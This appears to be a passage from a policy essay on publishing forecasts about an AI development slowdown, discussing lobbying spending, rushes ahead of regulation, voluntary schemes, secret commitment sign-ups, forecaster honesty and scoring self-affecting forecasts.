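Opponents may only have held back while voters were angry about data centers. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Hashim suspects it will return with a more partisan plan for 2028.

The spending that did happen achieved little. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most in any competitive general election race, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Alex Bores lost in New York after the group spent more than $8.1 million against him, but Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. His defeat is therefore a weaker warning to other politicians than it first appears.

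Super PACs may still deter politicians. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the power of the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs comes from lawmakers' fear of them. White also shows how such groups inflate their records with easy wins. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, report that one group on the other side won all six of its races, and it is worth checking how many of those were competitive.

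Threats can also bring supporters to the side being threatened. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates who take AI risks seriously after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. An announcement that provokes opponents may also prompt donors like him to give.

### Rushing to act before a limit

The best documented rush in AI was for chips. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent expected Washington to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 and asked for about a million of the chips, roughly a year's supply. KrASIA, republishing a Nikkei Asia report, valued the orders at more than $12 billion and said that several billion dollars' worth arrived before the restrictions came in April. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* gives a higher figure for the orders. Demand for AI was also growing quickly in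 China, so the companies would have bought some of these chips anyway.

Advance notice made the stockpiling possible. Fortune (2023) reported that in October 2023 the US government told Nvidia that an earlier set of rules applied immediately, when Chinese companies had more than $5 billion of outstanding orders for 2024.

Data center developers have behaved the same way. In April 2026, Virginia passed stricter pollution standards for data centers' diesel generators, starting July 1. Oil & Gas Watch found 19 applications that beat the deadline, nearly two-thirds of them from the last two weeks of June. Google applied for one site on June 30, with plans for only one of a possible four buildings. In Upper Merion, Pennsylvania, a developer filed eight projects about ten days before the township enacted new rules, according to Delco Today (2026).

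The rush can start before a government adopts a limit. A law firm advised developers to "act now" when officials in Prince William County, Virginia, had only begun the process of changing their zoning rules (*Venable's Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development*, 2026).

Economists have found similar behavior among landowners and energy companies. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, where the arrival of an endangered woodpecker could stop an owner from logging. Owners near woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. Derek Lemoine (2017) estimated that the expectation of limits under a US climate bill raised carbon dioxide emissions by over 12 million tons before the bill failed in the Senate in 2010. That is a fraction of 1 percent of a year's American emissions, but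 it shows that a limit can cause a rush even if it never takes effect.

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has sped up a training run for this reason. OpenAI's larger run in August 2026 could be an example, but ordinary competition explains it just as well.

Even a small rush by developers could cancel the benefit of an announcement. Suppose a report raises the chance of a 60-day wait by 2 percentage points, and the wait would delay dangerous capabilities by 120 days. The report then adds 2.4 days of expected delay. If it also leads developers to bring their work forward by three days, dangerous capabilities arrive, on average, slightly sooner than they would have without it.

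Lawmakers can remove much of the incentive to rush by setting an early cutoff date. Loudoun County, Virginia, tightened its data center rules on March 18, 2025, but exempted only certain applications from before February 12, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. Palm Beach County, Florida, stopped accepting applications while its staff were still drafting a moratorium, according to The Real Deal's *Palm Beach County pumps breaks on data center proposals* (2026). A 60-day wait could likewise cover every model that finishes training after the proposal appears. A developer would then gain nothing by finishing a week before the vote, though it could still stockpile chips.

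### Weaker schemes

Governments under pressure often choose the milder of two measures. Maryland's Anne Arundel County adopted a 15-month moratorium on data centers instead of a ban, and exempted expansions of existing sites (Gellman, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, 2026). After a lawsuit, a Texas county replaced its moratorium with a checklist for developers (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, 2026). In Washington, the calls for pacing in September led to the voluntary White House accord. At its first meeting in October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and started work on incident reporting.

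These cases don't show that the milder measure prevented a stronger one, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. An experiment gives better evidence. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. The nudge seemed to offer a solution without the cost. When the researchers explained how little it would achieve, offering the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax.

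Voluntary schemes can also fail to meet their own goals. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved their environmental record more slowly than companies outside it.

But some weak agreements grow stronger. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer called for research and cooperation without limiting the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments agreed on limits in Montreal two years later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want a partial measure to lead to a stronger one in the same way. Developers could use at most 15 percent of their computing power to improve AI capabilities, and auditors would verify how they use it. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too short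 to prevent an AI takeover but long enough to negotiate something more durable.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version of pacing if nobody works out a good one first. A forecaster can help by stating in advance which schemes would not count and how many days each would slow AI development. In Hagmann's experiment, that kind of information restored support for the stronger policy.

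### Five ways to publish

| Choice | Effect on expectations | Cost in accuracy and openness | Who might misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single probability | Strong, because it is easy to repeat | Hides the uncertainty and the assumptions | Campaigners and opponents, who can quote it without its definition |
| A range with its conditions | Weaker, but readers learn what would change the outcome | Low, though a range is harder to score | Either side, by quoting the end it prefers |
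| The indicators without a verdict | Varies, since readers draw their own conclusions | Open about the evidence, but leaves no forecast to check | Anyone who picks out one favorable indicator |
| The estimate in private | Small, and creates no common knowledge | The public can't see or correct it | Recipients, who can trade on it, lobby with it or leak it |
| Nothing yet | None, unless people expected a report | The estimate goes stale and nobody can learn from it | The forecaster, who can later claim to have known |

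It is usually best to publish a range along with the estimate under each condition. For the model question, the forecast could read: "The probability is about 4 percent, and probably between 2 and 12. If the coalition is near its tipping point, it is 40 percent, and if not, it is 1 percent." A company that wants to know whether its decision matters can learn more from the last two numbers than from the first.

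A forecaster who publishes only the indicators still influences readers by choosing which ones to include. This option makes most sense for someone who has collected good data but has no particular skill at forecasting.

Sharing the estimate privately is reasonable when the recipient needs it for a specific task, such as drafting a law in advance. Telling one developer what its rivals seem willing to do is harder to justify, because that developer could use the information to race. Delaying publication is sensible if publishing would expose people, such as employees still gathering signatures. The forecaster can then leave a dated copy with a third party, so that no one can change the estimate once the outcome is known.

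Readers also draw conclusions from when a report is published. If a forecaster publishes only when the probability rises, each new report will look like an announcement that the threshold is near. Publishing every quarter, even when little has changed, avoids this.

### A sign-up that stays secret

Organizers can avoid many of these problems by keeping a sign-up secret until enough people have joined. Opponents have nothing to attack in the meantime, and if too few people join, the failure isn't public.

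In late 2023, the United Auto Workers union used this method to organize nonunion car plants in the United States. Workers signed cards that their employer could not see. The union planned to keep each plant's total secret until 30 percent had signed, hold a rally at 50 percent, and demand recognition at 70 percent. At Volkswagen's plant in Tennessee, where the union had lost votes in 2014 and 2019, workers voted to join by 2,628 to 985 in April 2024.

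A month later, the same plan failed at Mercedes-Benz in Alabama. The union said a large majority there had signed cards, but it lost the vote by 2,642 to 2,045. By then the campaign was public, six Southern governors had spoken out against the union, and Mercedes had replaced the head of the plant. Secrecy had protected both campaigns at the start, but opponents could still act in the weeks between the announcement and the vote.

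In a version for AI developers, the commitments should therefore take effect as soon as they are published. Each of the three companies would give a trusted holder, such as a law firm, a signed commitment to a 60-day wait. If all three arrived by an agreed date, the holder would publish them. Otherwise the holder would destroy them and say nothing. This is an assurance contract that hides how many parties have signed, and it would need the same legal protection as one with a public count.

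With only three companies, however, the lack of an announcement reveals something about the rivals' choices. Suppose a company signs, thinking each of its two rivals has an independent 50 percent chance of signing. If the deadline passes without an announcement, the company knows that at least one rival refused, and the chance that any particular rival signed falls to 33 percent. Each further failure would make it more pessimistic. A failed secret petition among thousands of employees reveals much less.

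Forecasters also lose a source of evidence, because a secret sign-up one name short of its target looks the same from outside as one with no names. If a forecaster learns the count, publishing it would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret.

### Whether a forecaster may overstate momentum

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James described a few bandits robbing a train full of passengers. Each passenger is brave enough to resist, but fears that the bandits will shoot before anyone else stands up. If every passenger believed that the others would stand up too, they all would, and the belief would be true.

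A forecaster who favors a slowdown could use James's example to defend an exaggerated report. Publishing the exaggeration might make it true, and the stakes may include human survival. Opponents exaggerate too. If executives underestimate their rivals' willingness to slow down, an inflated number might even bring their beliefs closer to the truth.

But James's passenger risks his own life by standing up, whereas a forecaster who exaggerates puts other people at risk. Employees might quit, or a company might slow down alone, because of a number the forecaster didn't believe.

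Exaggerating may also make a slowdown less likely overall. Suppose an exaggerated report raises the chance of a slowdown this year by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that the threshold will be near in a later year, when a trusted report would add 20 points. The forecaster's reputation is then worth an expected 5 points. If the exaggeration has an even chance of destroying that reputation, the forecaster gives up an expected 2.5 points to gain 2. With other numbers, exaggerating could be the better choice, but the forecaster is poorly placed to judge them, because someone who badly wants a slowdown will tend to overestimate the gain.

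Other forecasters face the same choice. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call a similar problem the unilateralist's curse. If ten people each decide independently whether to exaggerate, the one most optimistic about the benefits can start a false alarm that damages the other nine. The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed in 1978 that a justifiable lie should survive public debate about the practice. Exaggerating a forecast fails this test, because it works only on readers who don't know the forecast is exaggerated.

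These objections are stronger than the case for exaggerating. A forecaster should publish the probability they would bet on, and is free to campaign for a slowdown separately and openly. Lifland does both in one post, where he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and estimates that Anthropic's delayed run will achieve little. The low estimate also supports his case for going further, so readers still need to check it, but they know his position.

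A forecaster can also make James's point honestly by writing, if the evidence supports it, that all three companies would probably adopt the wait if each expected the others to, but that none of them currently expects that.

### Scoring a forecast that may change its own outcome

Suppose the chance of a yes is 4 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability p changes it to

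g(p) = 0.04 + 0.3p.

A forecaster who publishes 4 percent will be slightly wrong, because publication raises the chance to 5.2 percent. A consistent forecast equals the chance that results from publishing it, so p = g(p), which gives about 5.7 percent. If opponents react more strongly than supporters, so that g(p) = 0.04 − 0.2p, the consistent forecast is about 3.3 percent. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a consistent forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the published number. There may be more than one, in which case the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

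Ordinary scoring rules can reward a forecaster for publishing the wrong number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower score is better. In the first example, publishing the consistent forecast of 5.7 percent gives an expected score of 0.054. Publishing zero discourages people from joining, which makes a no more likely and lowers the expected score to 0.040, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would publish zero.

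One remedy is to score a sealed estimate instead of the published forecast. After the forecast is published, a second forecaster who had no say in it makes a sealed estimate that accounts for the effects of publishing it. Someone forecasting many questions can also seal a forecast for each and then publish a random half. The forecasts that stay sealed can be scored fairly, and comparing outcomes between the two halves shows how much publication changes events.

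### Checklist before publishing

1. State the companies, the action and the date, and name the weaker schemes that would not count.
2. List what opponents, developers and governments could do with the number before that date.
3. If the report recommends a rule, propose a cutoff date that leaves nothing to gain from rushing.
4. Give a range and its conditions, and disclose whether you favor a slowdown.
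5. Publish on a date fixed in advance, and withhold only what would expose people or break a secret sign-up.
6. Write down the probability with and without publication, and deposit both with a third party.
7. Have a second forecaster seal an estimate after publication, and score that estimate alongside yours when the question closes.
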